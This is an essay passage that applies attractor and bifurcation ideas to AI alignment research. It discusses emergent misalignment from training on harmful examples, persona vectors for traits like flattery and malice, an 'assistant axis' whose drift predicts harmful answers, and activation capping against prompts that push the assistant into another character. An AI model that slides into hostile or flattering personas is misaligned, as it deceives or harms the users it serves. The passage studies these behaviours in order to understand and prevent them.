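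In 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch studied when the broad change happens during training on harmful examples. They used order parameters, the collective variables of Kelso's finger studies, but wrote them as plain questions, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values or how wordy it is. A language model judged the answers at successive stages of training. They also measured how far the whole distribution of answers had shifted, without choosing a question in advance. This let them estimate how much of the total change each question captured.

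One study found that a model's behavior changed rapidly, but later than the peak in the size of the weight updates, which other researchers had used as the sign of the transition. Someone who watches only the training statistics can therefore misjudge when the behavior changes. The study's method also guards against misreading a single test, since a model that becomes hostile may also become terser, and the overall shift includes both changes.

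A rapid transition need not be a bifurcation. In the selection equation with a difference of 0.2, a trait that starts at 0.01% takes about 35 time units to reach 10% and only 22 more to reach 90%. This looks like a threshold on a graph, but neither the rule nor the stability of any state changes. To show a bifurcation, researchers would have to vary a parameter, such as the proportion of bad code in the training data, and find a value at which one outcome stops being stable. Slower recovery from small disturbances near that value would be further evidence, as it was for the fingers. The hint experiment did vary a parameter, and the change occurred somewhere between hints that are right 25% and 50% of the time, but nobody measured recovery on either side. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that an agent in a simple grid world improved in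 sudden steps, each with a rise in the complexity of its policy, as the paper's theory had predicted.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 bears on how stable the misaligned state is. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues taught models to misbehave in one area only, by penalising any change outside it. Broad misconduct fitted the training data better than this narrow kind and withstood disturbances better, which helps explain why training usually produces it. But researchers at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's good conduct with only a few hundred harmless examples. So even if broad misconduct is an attractor of some kinds of training, a model can leave it when the training changes.

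### Directions for character

Researchers can also look for character traits in a model's internal activity. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors*. They prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattery or malice, and then to show the opposite. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's state space, and the position of any later state along it is a single number.

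Pushing the activity along such a direction made the trait stronger, so the direction has a causal effect on behaviour. Training on flawed data also moved models along these directions, and the size of the movement correlated closely with how much the trait increased. A model's position along such a direction is therefore a collective variable of the kind dynamicists look for. However, Chen and colleagues had to choose the trait first, so their method would miss an important change in a direction that nobody has named.

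In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and applied principal component analysis to the resulting activity. The main component, which they called the *assistant axis*, measured how far a model was from its usual assistant character. They then tracked the models' positions along this axis during long conversations. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near their usual position. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away from it, and the further away they were, the more likely they were to give harmful answers.

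Lu and colleagues found that a model's position after a message depended mostly on that message and much less on its previous position, so "drift" is a misleading word if it suggests a gradual buildup. The model in such a conversation keeps moving because new messages keep moving it, whereas the aggressive state in Nair's mice outlasted the intruder. If the user changes the subject to a spreadsheet, we would expect the model to move most of the way back. The new input would cause that return, so the return would not by itself show an attractor.

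The researchers also prevented drift by capping the activity along the axis to keep it within the normal range. This roughly halved harmful answers to prompts that tried to turn the assistant into another character, with little or no loss of ability. The cap is a useful safeguard, but the stability comes from the cap rather than from any tendency of the model to return to that range by itself.

### When "attractor" is earned

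Several proposals for AI alignment now use terms from dynamical systems theory. Laukkonen and colleagues describe an AI system's behaviour as a landscape in which flattery, manipulation and false claims are basins on one side, rules are hills that steer the system away from them, and "positive attractors" on the other side correspond to human flourishing. They suggest that training a system towards these attractors would keep it out of the shallower basins, whereas present methods deal with one failure at a time.

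The picture is sensible in one respect, since a list of prohibitions does not amount to an aim. But nothing in it has been measured, and "attractor" here means roughly "a stable habit we would like". The axes are not quantities, no equation describes how the system moves, and nobody has shown that flattery is a shallow basin and flourishing a deep one.

To call a state an attractor, a researcher has to specify what moves and on which timescale. With frozen weights, a model's values can shift within a conversation but its learned tendencies cannot, so a claim about those tendencies has to be about training. The researcher then has to show that different starting points lead to the same state, and that the system returns to it after a disturbance ends. A disturbance large enough to prevent the return would locate the edge of the basin. The experiments that stimulated neurons in mice met most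 of these requirements.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, they nearly always moved on to consciousness and then to gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations in which the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This convergence from such different starting points comes fairly close to showing an attractor in the dynamical-systems sense, though one that belongs to two coupled systems, each responding to the other. The finding does not include a measurement of whether the conversations return to these themes after a disturbance, such as an experimenter inserting a few turns about tax law.

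OpenAI's trained traits meet a different part of the standard, resistance to change. Hostile prompts shifted the model much less than they shifted the baseline, and harmful training eroded the traits more slowly. These results don't show that the traits would recover once shifted.

In the missing experiment, developers would train a model to be honest, train it briefly on flattering answers until its honesty falls by a measured amount, and then continue training on material that rewards neither honesty nor flattery. If honesty recovers from any moderate fall, it is an attractor of that training. If it stays at the lower level, it is like the two traits that earn equal rewards, and it will last only until later training happens to move it.
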